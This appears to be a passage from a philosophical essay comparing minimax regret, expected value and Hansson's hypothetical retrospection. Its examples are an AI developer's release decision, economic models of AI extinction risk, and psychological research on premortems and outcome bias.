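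Savage, who introduced minimax regret in 1951, preferred to call the shortfall a "loss" because he thought "regret" was charged with emotion. His main argument for minimax regret over maximin is that maximin can lead people to ignore evidence. In an example from Hodges and Lehmann, someone watches many tosses of a possibly biased coin, then states a probability *q* that the next toss will be heads. She pays a fine of (1 − *q*)² if it is heads and *q*² if it is tails. If the coin is fair, her expected fine is at least a quarter whatever she says. Under maximin, she guards against that case by answering one half, even after a thousand heads in a row. Regret excludes the part of the fine that she could not have avoided, so a person who minimises it will use what she has seen.

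Something similar happens if the company can run another test on its model. Suppose the test clears nine in ten harmless models and one in a hundred dangerous ones. The company could release the model to everyone if it passes and hold it back if it fails. On average this policy yields 90 if the model lacks the ability and −10 if it has it. Its regret is 10 either way, far below the 55 for restricted release, so minimax regret favours the policy. Under maximin the company would still hold the model back, because −10 is worse than 0, even if the test cleared only one dangerous model in a billion. Minimax regret thus ignores the 5 per cent, but it can take the test's error rates into account.

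The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out a stranger defect in the rule. Adding an option that the decision-maker will not choose can change which of the others she should choose. Savage compares this to a customer who switches from chicken to duck because he learns that the butcher also has geese.

This can happen to the company too. Suppose someone proposes spending the year rewriting the clinics' records software instead of releasing anything. If the model lacks the ability, most of this work is wasted and the payoff is −50. If it has the ability, rivals' models probably have it too, so the new software would prevent attacks that holding back the model would not, and the payoff is 80. The best payoff in that column rises from 0 to 80, so the regret of every other option there rises by 80.

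| Alternative | Regret if it lacks the ability | Regret if it has the ability | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 0 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Restricted release | 55 | 120 | 120 |
| Holding back | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Rewriting the software | 150 | 0 | 150 |

Minimax regret now recommends holding back instead of restricted release, only because the rewriting was added as an alternative, even though the company rejects the rewriting itself. Expected value and maximin don't have this problem, since they score each alternative by its own payoffs.

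Savage agreed that nobody could claim such a rule picks the best alternative, but said he knew of nobody who did. He thought of it as a rule of thumb for people who cannot settle on probabilities. He also found the pattern natural in a group. A banquet committee that is about to agree on chicken may compromise on duck after hearing that goose is available. A company's safety and sales teams could shift their compromise in the same way. This explains the groups' behavior but gives patients no reason to accept the result. By the 1972 edition of his book, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

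He had another complaint, which also applies to Hansson's formula. Suppose someone estimates a coin's bias from 100,000 tosses and wants to keep the squared error small. The usual estimate is the proportion of heads, but minimax regret requires moving it slightly towards one half. This improves the worst case by about 0.6 per cent but makes the estimate worse whenever the true bias is more than about 0.04 from one half. Rules based only on the worst result lead to such choices. Hansson's formula would likewise rank an alternative with a violation of 1 in every branch above one with a violation of 2 in a single branch and none elsewhere.

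### Does hypothetical retrospection depend on the list too?

Hansson intends the grade to depend on what other options were available. He defines a hypothetical retrospection as an evaluation of a decision "in relation to its alternatives". The grade of 2 for holding back assumed that the company had a safer way to help some patients. If the company had no staff to monitor forty clinics, it could tell patients that its only other choice was to endanger everyone, and a 1 might be fairer.

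Moral judgements often work like this. Tenants would probably judge a landlord who missed a gas leak more harshly if he could have bought a detector for twenty euros than if he had no way of detecting the leak.

The butcher's customer is also odd because the goose affects the choice even though the customer doesn't want it. The proposal to rewrite the software can show whether this happens in hypothetical retrospection. After an attack on one of the forty clinics, its patients could now complain that the company should have done the rewriting first. The company would reply that the work would probably have been wasted and would have left every clinic without the model for a year. If this is a good reply, restricted release keeps its grade of 1 and the company still chooses it. If the rewriting had been quick and cheap, the reply would fail, but then the company should choose the rewriting.

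The customer's pattern would appear only if the patients had a serious complaint against the company for not doing something that would have been a worse wrong. Such complaints are hard to take seriously, because "that would have been worse" is usually an excellent defence. But Hansson's formula does not rule the pattern out, so a careless grader could still produce it.

The two rules also differ when the list of options is incomplete. Minimax regret compares only the options somebody has written down. If the company never considers monitoring forty clinics, the regrets are 1,000 for general release and 100 for holding back, and nothing in the calculation shows that an option is missing. Under hypothetical retrospection, a patient looking back can ask why the company did not think of it.

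### Is it minimax regret with moral grades?

Under both rules, the company fills a table with numbers that are zero when nothing is wrong, finds the highest number in each row, and chooses the row where that number is lowest. If the company defined the degree of violation as the shortfall from the best payoff in the same column, Hansson's formula would be minimax regret.

His conditions do not allow that definition. The regret of 55 for restricted release compares it with what the company would have done had it known that the model was harmless. The company did not know this, so it has a good defence and the violation grade is 0. Restricted release has a larger regret if the model lacks the ability (55 against 40), but a larger violation if the model has it (1 against 0). Both rules recommend restricted release in the original case, but for different reasons, and their recommendations differ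 when the danger becomes tiny or falls on outsiders.

The company must know the size of each payoff to calculate a regret, whereas Hansson's formula uses only the order of the grades. Grades are easier to supply than payoffs, but they give critics less to check. An outsider can recalculate a regret of 100 − 45, but can only argue about whether an unprotected patient has a stronger complaint than one whose records were locked for a few days.

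The two rules differ most over decisions by lot. Savage follows Wald in letting the decision-maker leave her choice to chance. Under minimax regret, she should toss a coin to decide whether to accept an even bet about which she knows nothing. In the original clinics' case, the same theory would have the company draw a random number, releasing the model to everyone with a probability of about 1.5 per cent and otherwise to the forty clinics. This lowers the largest expected regret from 55 to about 54.2. But if the draw led to general release and criminals then locked the records of hundreds of clinics, the company would have to tell the patients that it had released the model to everyone because of a random number, even though it had thought restricted release the better choice. Drawing lots may still be a fair way to decide which clinics get the forty places.

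## The argument with expected value

In the clinics' case, a company that used hypothetical retrospection gave up a little expected value to make a choice it could better defend to patients. Hansson thinks such trades are often right. His first argument is about what people say after accidents.

### Expected value after an accident

Hansson's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. After a serious accident, almost nobody defends it as an acceptable cost of a policy that was best on average.
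2. A good decision rule should still seem right after the events it allowed for.
3. Expected value is therefore not a stable guide.

Suppose a railway company decides against a safety barrier because the same money would save more lives elsewhere. Its calculation includes a small chance of a fatal crash at that spot. If the crash happens, the company is unlikely to tell the bereaved that it had already counted these deaths and still found the policy best.

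Besides companies' reactions, Hansson cites the boards that investigate accidents. Their instructions are to find out what happened, why, and how to avoid a similar event, but not whether the accident was defensible in an expected-value calculation. This is weak evidence, because the boards exist to prevent accidents. An investigator whose instructions leave out the price of sprinklers may still think the price matters.

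Lehner and Yeo (2025) give a better example in *When is using AI the rational choice?* A study released in September 2023 found that Cruise's self-driving taxis in San Francisco caused 94 per cent fewer accidents than comparable taxis with human drivers. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and pushed them into a Cruise taxi, which stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew Cruise's licence. General Motors took the taxis off the road everywhere and gave up its investment in them about a year later. The overall safety record does not seem to have mattered much to these decisions.

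The Cruise case supports the first premise but makes the conclusion doubtful. If the taxis were that much safer, withdrawing them probably led to more injuries. The mistake would then have been to abandon the calculation, and the public reaction would be a poor guide to what Cruise should have done.

Companies have other reasons for silence. A company that called its victims an expected cost would frighten its customers and help the lawyers suing it. Lehner and Yeo mention a radiologist who was sued for missing a cancer. The defence argued that nobody could have read the image correctly without already knowing where the cancer was, but the plaintiff still received over $800,000. Even people with no stake in a decision may judge it by how it turned out, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias.

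Hansson can answer that hypothetical retrospection excludes these influences, since the decision-maker judges her choice by what she knew when she made it. But that answer also removes the supposed instability. If the railway's policy was best on average given what the company knew, that is still true after the crash. Anyone who thinks this reason is inadequate afterwards should have thought so beforehand. Imagining the crash may help people notice that they never fully accepted the reason, but it takes a separate moral argument to show that they are right to reject it.

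The second premise has a similar problem, because "still seems right" can mean two things. If it means that people remain comfortable with the rule, then comfort is the wrong test. Parents may be unable to feel comfortable about a vaccination after their child has a rare reaction to it, while a fanatic may be comfortable with anything. If it means that people would be justified in standing by the rule, the premise is hard to deny. But then the first premise must be that people are justified in abandoning expected value, which companies' statements after accidents cannot show.

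Hansson's rule may also leave people uncomfortable, since they can rarely say after a serious accident that they did enough. A person who follows it can reply that she foresaw this, but so can someone who calculated expected values.

Still, people sometimes defend a bad outcome by citing the odds. A surgeon whose patient has died can tell the family that the operation was the patient's best chance of living. This is a good defence because the patient bore the risk, stood to gain from it and agreed to it. The railway has no such defence for passengers who died so that it could save more people elsewhere. The stability argument is most convincing when it rests on this moral difference, which is the subject of another of Hansson's objections.

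### Gains to some and losses to others

In one of Hansson's examples, a polluting factory's benefits to the Swedish population outweigh the total harm it does to health. The people who live nearby bear all of that harm and get only a small share of the benefits, but this makes no difference to an expected-value calculation that adds up everybody's gains and losses.

Hansson also imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death each. The expected numbers of deaths are 0.9 and 10. Hansson thinks a rational manager may still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair. Many people would disagree, since about ten neighbours would die and they have rights too.

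Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more convincing example, a choice between exposing one person to a 90 per cent chance of death and exposing a hundred people to a 1 per cent chance each. The expected numbers of deaths are now 0.9 and 1, so minimising expected deaths still means endangering the one person. If he died, it would be hard to tell his family that he had been put in such danger to lower expected deaths by 0.1. If one of the hundred died instead, the decision-maker could say that she had spread the danger as widely as possible.

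The entry also objects that expected value rules out extra caution about disasters. A 1-in-1,000 chance of one death means 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths means 0.0005. Someone who counts every death equally and maximises expected value must prefer the second risk, even if she especially wants to avoid a disaster. She could instead treat fifty deaths at once as more than fifty times as bad as one. Hansson accepts that expected value does not require counting every death equally, but notes that risk analysts almost always do.

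Hansson's remaining objection is that expected value requires an exact probability for every possible event. Lehner and Yeo treat it as an ideal that people can only approximate, and argue that the best approximation need not involve writing down any numbers. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the calculation is impossible. But it gives little help to a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its model is, because the developer still has to decide which choice comes closest to the ideal.

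### Seat belts and one-off decisions

Hansson thinks expected value is often a good guide when someone makes many similar decisions and wants to improve the total result. Suppose a country expects 300 road deaths a year if seat belts are compulsory and 400 if they are optional. If the estimates are right and the aim is to reduce deaths, the government should make seat belts compulsory.

Expected value and hypothetical retrospection lead to the same choice about compulsory seat belts, unless the government strongly objects to protecting people against their will. By the law of large numbers, good and bad luck largely cancel out over many independent accidents. If the deaths are independent, there is less than a 1-in-10,000 chance that a year with compulsory seat belts will have more deaths than a year without. A government that left seat belts optional would have to look back on about a hundred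 more deaths each year.

Hansson finds no compelling reason to go by expected value in a one-off decision about a rare event. He compares a 0.1 per cent chance of an event that kills fifty people with a 10 per cent chance of an event that kills one. The first option has fewer expected deaths, 0.05 against 0.1, but nobody can know that it will lead to fewer deaths.

Luck can take many repetitions to cancel out. If a regulator faced this choice 1,000 times and always took the first option, there would still be about a 17 per cent chance that more people would die in total than if it had always taken the second. After 100,000 independent repetitions, the chance would be negligible.

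Hansson accepts that the regulator can adopt expected value as a policy for a large group of decisions, even if they are not identical, such as all those about safety equipment in cars. A larger group can absorb larger accidents. But people can only handle so many issues together, and how they group them can affect the result. For example, protecting workers from radiation may get a different priority if officials group it with other radiation problems rather than with other dangers at work.

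Some losses are too large to be offset by the gains from other decisions. Hansson's examples are nuclear war and a major ecological threat to human life. An AI developer could therefore use expected value to decide how strictly to filter millions of ordinary medical questions, but has much less reason to rely on averages when a release might cause a catastrophe. The developer will make few such decisions, and if humans went extinct, there would be no later decisions to make up for the loss.

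### Growth against extinction

Economists and philosophers have nevertheless applied expected value to AI's largest risks. They usually calculate *expected utility*, which is expected value with each outcome measured by how good it is for people. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who can use an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, with a constant yearly risk of ending humanity. The planner should keep using it until

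*v* = *g*/*δ*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. A typical estimate for the United States is about $250,000 for a year of life, and average consumption is about $40,000, so *v* starts at about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from further consumption.

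If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 10. If each doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount, which economists call log utility, *v* reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level, after forty years of growth. By then the AI has had about a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 5, already below 6, so the planner should not use the AI at all. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

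The result also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones represents by γ. Log utility corresponds to γ = 1, and when γ is above 1 there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the planner stops after four and a half years, when the total risk of extinction is about 4 per cent.

Jones also considers a single gamble in which humanity either dies out at once or gets the benefits of AI. The table gives the highest extinction risk the planner should accept.

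| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, but halving the death rate justifies much more. Longer lives lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, and the planner can compare them directly with the lives that extinction would cut short.

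Jones did not try to settle whether to stop AI, but wanted to show how the answer depends on the assumptions. The model shows this dependence, but it would be a weak defence of a particular launch. A developer that had relied on a 1 per cent estimate would have to explain why it had ruled out 2 per cent. It could make a stronger case by showing that the launch was acceptable under every plausible estimate.

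### Surgery for everyone

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. People are already dying of disease and old age, and a superintelligence might cure them. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now. He supposes that they can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence, or 1,400 years if it arrives safely and gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the probability that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch increases life expectancy when

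(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make the technology safer. In the simplest version, the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay is about eight months.

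The answer can change completely if people care less about benefits the longer they have to wait for them. For an initial risk of 50 per cent, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Future years count fully | Future years discounted by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
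| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Without discounting, a successful launch makes the rest of a person's life 35 times as valuable. With a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, the rest of that life becomes only about 1.8 times as valuable, because the distant centuries count for very little. The highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch, compared with never launching, then falls from 97 to about 44 per cent.

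Bostrom adds further complications, such as giving more weight to people who are badly off and letting safety tests influence the decision. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He leaves out the interests of future generations, though he notes that counting them could in theory justify very long delays. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

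The comparison with surgery is helpful because it shows that people also die during a delay. But a surgeon normally operates with the patient's consent, and nobody has obtained consent from everyone whom a superintelligence might kill. Bostrom also points out that the old and the sick gain more from an early launch than the young and healthy, who can wait for a safer one. After a disaster, a developer could tell an 80-year-old that the launch had been her best chance of a longer life, but the same defence might be false for her grandchild.

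The simple calculation also doesn't distinguish a chance that everyone dies from the certainty that a corresponding share of people die. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. A launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people would then increase average life expectancy, as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Jones acknowledges a similar feature of his own model, in which the planner treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. He adds that many people would not see the two as equivalent, which could justify more caution.

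In hypothetical retrospection, the decision-maker would have to defend the certain killing to the people who died, and "the survivors gained more than you lost" would be a terrible defence. She could defend a shared gamble more easily, since everyone had a chance of benefiting. But a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone would be extremely hard to defend to those who had not agreed to it.

### Blame for using AI

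Lehner and Yeo apply expected utility to a more ordinary decision, whether a clinic should use AI to help its doctors find cancer in medical images. Their invented figures imply the following results for every 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer:

| | Cancers found | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 145 | 55 |
| Doctor with AI | 160 | 40 |

The AI leads doctors to find 25 cancers they would have missed, but also to miss 10 they would have found. Lehner and Yeo call the second kind of error a counterfactual miss because it would not have happened without the AI.

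The average score per patient, leaving out any credit or blame for using AI, is 0.40 with AI and 0.18 without. If the clinic discovers a counterfactual miss, which is assumed to have an 80 per cent chance, the miss scores an extra −30 for the lawsuits and criticism that could follow. These misses happen to 1 per cent of patients, so they lower the average by 0.01 × 0.8 × 30 = 0.24. Smaller amounts of credit and blame bring the final score to about 0.152, below the score without AI. A clinic that goes by its own expected utility should therefore reject the AI, even though its patients would be better off with it.

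The result depends on blame for a few patients. Using AI would score better than not using it if the extra score were −26 instead of −30, or if the clinic learned of the extra cancers found with AI as often as it learned of the extra misses. Lehner and Yeo assume that it learns of only 1 per cent of those successes, because nobody investigates a correct diagnosis.

A clinic can thus include the reaction to accidents in its calculation, which partly answers Hansson's charge of instability. But doing so in this way protects the clinic at its patients' expense. In hypothetical retrospection, the possibility of blame would not by itself make using the AI indefensible. The clinic could tell a patient whose cancer it missed that the AI had improved her chances. If it rejected the AI, it would have to explain to 25 other patients why it had not used a tool that would have found their cancers.

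The clinic may also have a better alternative. In one of Lehner and Yeo's simulations, doctors accept the AI's confident findings of cancer but judge every other image themselves. This nearly eliminates the harm from blame and keeps much of the benefit to patients. A developer should look for similar ways to limit a model's use before concluding that it must choose between the public's interests and its own.

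### The case from consistency

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) notes that arguments from long-run results have become less popular. Another defence of expected utility relies on mathematical proofs about consistent preferences, often called coherence theorems. The best known is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 set out conditions for choosing between lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities:

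- *Completeness:* given any two lotteries, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity:* if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity:* if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence:* if she likes A at least as much as B, she likes a chance of A at least as much as the same chance of B, provided that the rest of the lottery is the same.

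They proved that if a person's preferences meet these conditions, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Savage proved a similar result for choices without known probabilities, in which the probabilities are also derived from the person's preferences. Anyone whose preferences do not fit expected utility must therefore break at least one of the conditions.

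Independence is probably the most disputed of the four. Suppose a doctor has one dose of medicine and two equally sick patients, and thinks giving the dose to either would be equally good. Independence implies that she should think tossing a coin is no better than picking one of them. Many people would prefer the coin because it gives both patients a fair chance.

A defender of expected utility can answer that "Anna gets the dose after a fair toss" and "Anna gets the dose because the doctor picked her" are different outcomes. Most decision theorists let outcomes include any fact that matters to the person choosing. But if outcomes include fairness and consent, the theorem is a much weaker objection to Hansson, because it requires only that preferences be consistent, not that they depend solely on the total number of deaths. A developer could hold back a model to avoid endangering people who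 had nothing to gain from it and still satisfy all four conditions.

Peter Hammond's 1988 result is harder to answer. He proved that people who do not maximise expected utility will, over a series of choices, be either inconsistent or non-consequentialist. Roughly, they will either abandon their own plans or let something other than the remaining consequences influence their choices. Hansson can accept the second possibility, because he wants people to consider how a situation came about as well as how it ends. For example, if a developer has promised the public a safety review, that promise can be a reason to hold the review even when skipping it would have slightly better expected consequences.

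### Choices that are worse on average

Someone who rejects expected value will sometimes choose an option with a worse average result, and over many decisions these losses can add up. This is probably the strongest practical objection to hypothetical retrospection. In the clinics' case, the expected value of restricted release was 4.25 points lower than that of general release.

A user of the method can reply that a company making one such decision never receives the average. Even over a hundred independent releases like that one, general release would have the higher total only about 62 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 releases it would almost certainly do better, but no developer will make that many. Where losses reliably add up, as with seat belts, the people who bear them have a strong complaint, which the user has to take into account.

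This reply is weaker if she judges every decision separately. Suppose a developer postpones each of fifty medical models by a month for another safety test. Each delay might be easy to defend, because one month makes little difference and the test could reveal a serious fault. But if the tests rarely find anything, the fifty delays together could leave nearly all patients worse off.

She can correct this by looking back on the whole series and asking whether the policy of always waiting was defensible. Hansson's formula does not specify which decisions she should judge together, just as expected value does not specify how a regulator should group its rules. It would be sensible for a developer to choose the grouping before it knows the results, because otherwise it could pick whichever one made its record look best.

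## Whether looking back adds anything

Hansson's decision-maker imagines looking back from the future, but she may judge her choice only by what she was justified in believing and what she valued when she made it. Since she already has both when choosing, she could apparently judge each option directly. Hansson raises this objection in the 2007 paper, asking why anyone should go mentally "forwards and backwards" in time to reach a verdict about the present.

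### The objection applied to the formula

Hansson's conditions let the grade *f*(*a*,*v*), an alternative's degree of violation from one viewpoint, depend on the alternatives the decision-maker had, on what she was justified in believing, and on her present values. None of these differs between viewpoints. So for any two viewpoints *v* and *w* that follow *a*,

*f*(*a*,*v*) = *f*(*a*,*w*).

If *g*(*a*) is this single grade, the maximum of *f*(*a*,*v*) over all viewpoints is also *g*(*a*), because *f*(*a*,*v*) is the same from every viewpoint. Under the rule, she must then choose an alternative with the lowest *g*(*a*), so the viewpoints no longer affect her choice. Hansson asked only whether looking back is worth the trouble. Nobody appears to have published the further step of applying his question to the formula.

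The factory owner's fire alarm scored 0 without a fire and 2 after one, because he had overlooked a worker with poor hearing. But if overlooking the worker was wrong, it was just as wrong when there was no fire, so the alarm should have the same score in both columns.

If the objection is right, no alternative could be acceptable in one branch and unacceptable in another, so there would also be no need for Hansson's wide sense of "dilemma". The only dilemmas would be the usual kind, in which every option is wrong.

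Hansson's condition that the judgement should cover the whole course of events does not show that looking back adds anything. A developer that hides a flaw in its model for months behaves worse than one that warns its users at once, but hiding the flaw is a later decision. It counts against the release only if the developer could have foreseen that it would hide the flaw, and in that case it could have foreseen this whichever branch came about.

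Hansson also remarks that an accident gives people a reason to ask whether they were justified in thinking it improbable. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) explain that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, as outsiders often don't. Someone judging her own choice already knows what she knew, and an accident she has only imagined gives her no evidence.

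The developer in the earlier example has a 1 per cent chance of having designed its tests badly, which accounts for more than four fifths of the total risk. After a disaster, bad tests would therefore be the most likely explanation. The developer can work this out now, which is useful because it shows which part of its defence people would attack. But a disaster would not change how reasonable it was to accept the 1 per cent chance.

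### Looking back as an aid to judgement

Hansson replies that the realism of hindsight adds "seriousness and concreteness" to moral reflection and can therefore change its result. He compares this to considering a decision from the perspective of other people it concerns.

This reply holds even if an ideal judge would give the same grade from every viewpoint. Real people may notice from one viewpoint what they missed from another. Similarly, adding a column of figures again from the bottom doesn't change the correct total, but it is a good way to catch a mistake.

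The reply is a better defence of the procedure than of the formula. If all the grades for an option ought to be equal, any difference between them means at least one is wrong, and the formula always uses the harshest one. Suppose an option's correct grade is 2, but someone who imagines a branch is equally likely to grade it 1, 2 or 3. The chance that she gives at least one 3 is 56 per cent if she looks back from two branches and 98 per cent if she looks back from ten, so the option would look worse merely because she had examined it more thoroughly.

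She would do better to try to explain any difference. If the owner gives the alarm a 2 after imagining the fire, he should ask why. He may have remembered the worker with poor hearing. He could have thought of that worker beforehand, so the 2 applies to every branch. But if he gave the 2 only because he was picturing somebody in a hospital bed, he has found no new reason and should return to 0. Hansson's search for the branch in which an option is hardest to defend is still useful as a way to find neglected reasons.

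### Different people with different complaints

The grades may still differ even for an ideal judge, because the company has to answer different people in each branch. If it puts the clinics' model on general release and criminals then attack, it has to answer patients whose records are locked. If it restricts the release and the model proves harmless, it has to answer patients outside the forty clinics who took a dangerous combination of medicines. One of these answers may be better than the other.

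Let *c*(*a*,*p*) be the strength of the complaint that person *p* still has against alternative *a* after hearing the company's best defence. Suppose *f*(*a*,*v*) is the strongest such complaint among the people who have been harmed as of viewpoint *v*. Then *f*(*a*,*v*) varies with *v*, and its maximum over all viewpoints is the strongest complaint anyone could have against *a* in any of the futures. Hansson's formula applies unchanged, and under it the company should choose the alternative against which the strongest complaint is weakest.

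But do only the people who come to harm have a complaint? General release puts every patient at the same clinic in the same danger. If the company wrongs people by exposing them to a risk, as Hansson's proposed right implies, the patients who escape have the same complaint as the patients who don't. In that case the strongest complaint is

max over *p* of *c*(*a*,*p*),

which does not mention viewpoints. The company still has to find the highest number, but it compares people, not futures. A list of everyone affected, with the risks and benefits for each, would do the same work.

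The grades vary between branches only if suffering harm gives someone a stronger complaint than merely being exposed to the risk of it. Accepting this means taking a side in the contractualists' dispute about whether to judge complaints before or after the outcome. Suikkanen observes in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that judging by people's prospects beforehand gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who they are, and that judging by outcomes has counterintuitive results. The software in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) can give different verdicts for different futures, since it faults an action where there was a foreseeable violation that another action could have avoided.

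Perhaps harm changes what the company owes people, but not how wrong its choice was. Only a patient whose records were locked can ask for compensation, for example. This would explain why the branches seem so different morally even if the choice was equally wrong in all of them. Imagining these futures would still help the company work out what complaints people could have. It cannot list in advance the people fraudsters will rob, but it can imagine the robbery and ask what the victims would say.

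### Evidence from imagined failures

On either reply, much of the method's value depends on psychology. Hansson's reply works only if people judge better after imagining that an accident has happened, and he supports that assumption with examples from risk management but no experiments. Psychologists have tested a similar technique called *prospective hindsight*, in which people imagine that a future event has already occurred and explain why it did.

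Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published the best-known result in 1989. According to Collins's *The premortem*, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were. Gary Klein nevertheless wrote in 2007 that the technique "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". A longer list may or may not contain more useful reasons.

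Klein was recommending the *premortem*, an exercise in which the leader tells a project team that its project has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every possible cause alone, they take turns reading out their causes, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan. People can be good at explaining why a plan failed but bad at judging whether it was wrong to choose it, which is what hypothetical retrospection requires.

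Researchers have found fairly consistently that premortems lower people's confidence. Collins reports a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an influenza outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students evaluated a university's plan for a security breach. Those who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task, and the effect was large (*d* = 0.81, in standard deviations). But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and the exercise might also make them doubt a good plan.

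Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 experiment, which Collins also describes, is better evidence for Hansson because it measured the quality of the teams' work. Teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Experts who did not know which method each team had used then scored the results. Teams that held a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at spotting dangers that people had missed in the real project the scenario was based on.

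Brainstorming is a weak comparison, though, because an analyst could also ask what the worst case is without pretending that it has happened. *Improving Planning*, a 2017 thesis, compared premortems with a worst-case method. Among 72 people evaluating their own group's engineering plan, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. Among 82 people evaluating a complex, unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the methods led people to different kinds of reasons. This gives a developer some grounds for using both, particularly for a model unlike any it has released before.

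The thesis also tested whether a premortem changes how people act. Fifty-two army cadets worked in teams on six field exercises, half with a premortem and half with the standard military procedure. The premortem teams committed fewer fouls, became less fixated, and took no longer to plan.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) is less encouraging. In three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants, people predicted sports results or set themselves a goal, such as improving their health. Imagining failure lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led them to blame their failure more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and less on their own skill or effort. The researchers found no difference in whether people then acted to improve their results.

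People who use hypothetical retrospection to make moral choices risk using it to prepare excuses. For example, a developer might imagine criminals carrying out an attack with its AI and think first of how ingenious they were. It would learn more by asking why, in that scenario, nobody followed up a tester's report.

Some evidence also counts against Hansson's claims about concreteness and seriousness. *Prototypical prospection* (2012) argues that people imagine future events as more typical than the past events they remember, partly because real events constrain memory. An imagined accident may therefore be a stock one, with obvious victims and an obvious cause. A developer can correct for this by building its branches from records of real incidents, which contain details that people would be unlikely to invent.

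Imagining a future act as already done could make it seem less serious. Burns, Caruso and Bartels found in *Predicting premeditation* that people judge the same act as more intentional, and the same wrong as deserving harsher punishment, if it lies in the future rather than the past. In one experiment, 472 people imagined a game in which a stranger chose a die that was selfish, fair or generous towards them. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the stronger emotions that future acts arouse. However, a person using hypothetical retrospection also imagines the victims of her decision, which these experiments did not ask people to do after making a choice of their own.

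### How a known outcome distorts judgement

If looking back changes people's judgements, it may change them for the worse. Baron and Hershey gave twenty students brief medical cases, including one about a man with heart trouble. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8 per cent of patients. His physician decides to operate. The students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

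This is *outcome bias*. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of the heart case (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The effect was large (*d* between 0.77 and 1.1, depending on whether the patient or the physician decided). Even among people who said that outcomes should not count, *d* was 0.64.

That last figure is a problem for Hansson's requirement to judge by what one knew at the time, because people can sincerely accept the requirement and still break it. The scenarios were imaginary, as Hansson's branches are, so even an imagined outcome can have this effect.

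How far the bias extends to moral judgements is less clear. Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported in 2010 that chance outcomes influence how ethical people think a decision was, especially if they can identify the victim. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not find the effect in its main test. One failed replication does not settle this, but it is a reason not to assume that moral judgements shift as much as ratings of medical decisions.

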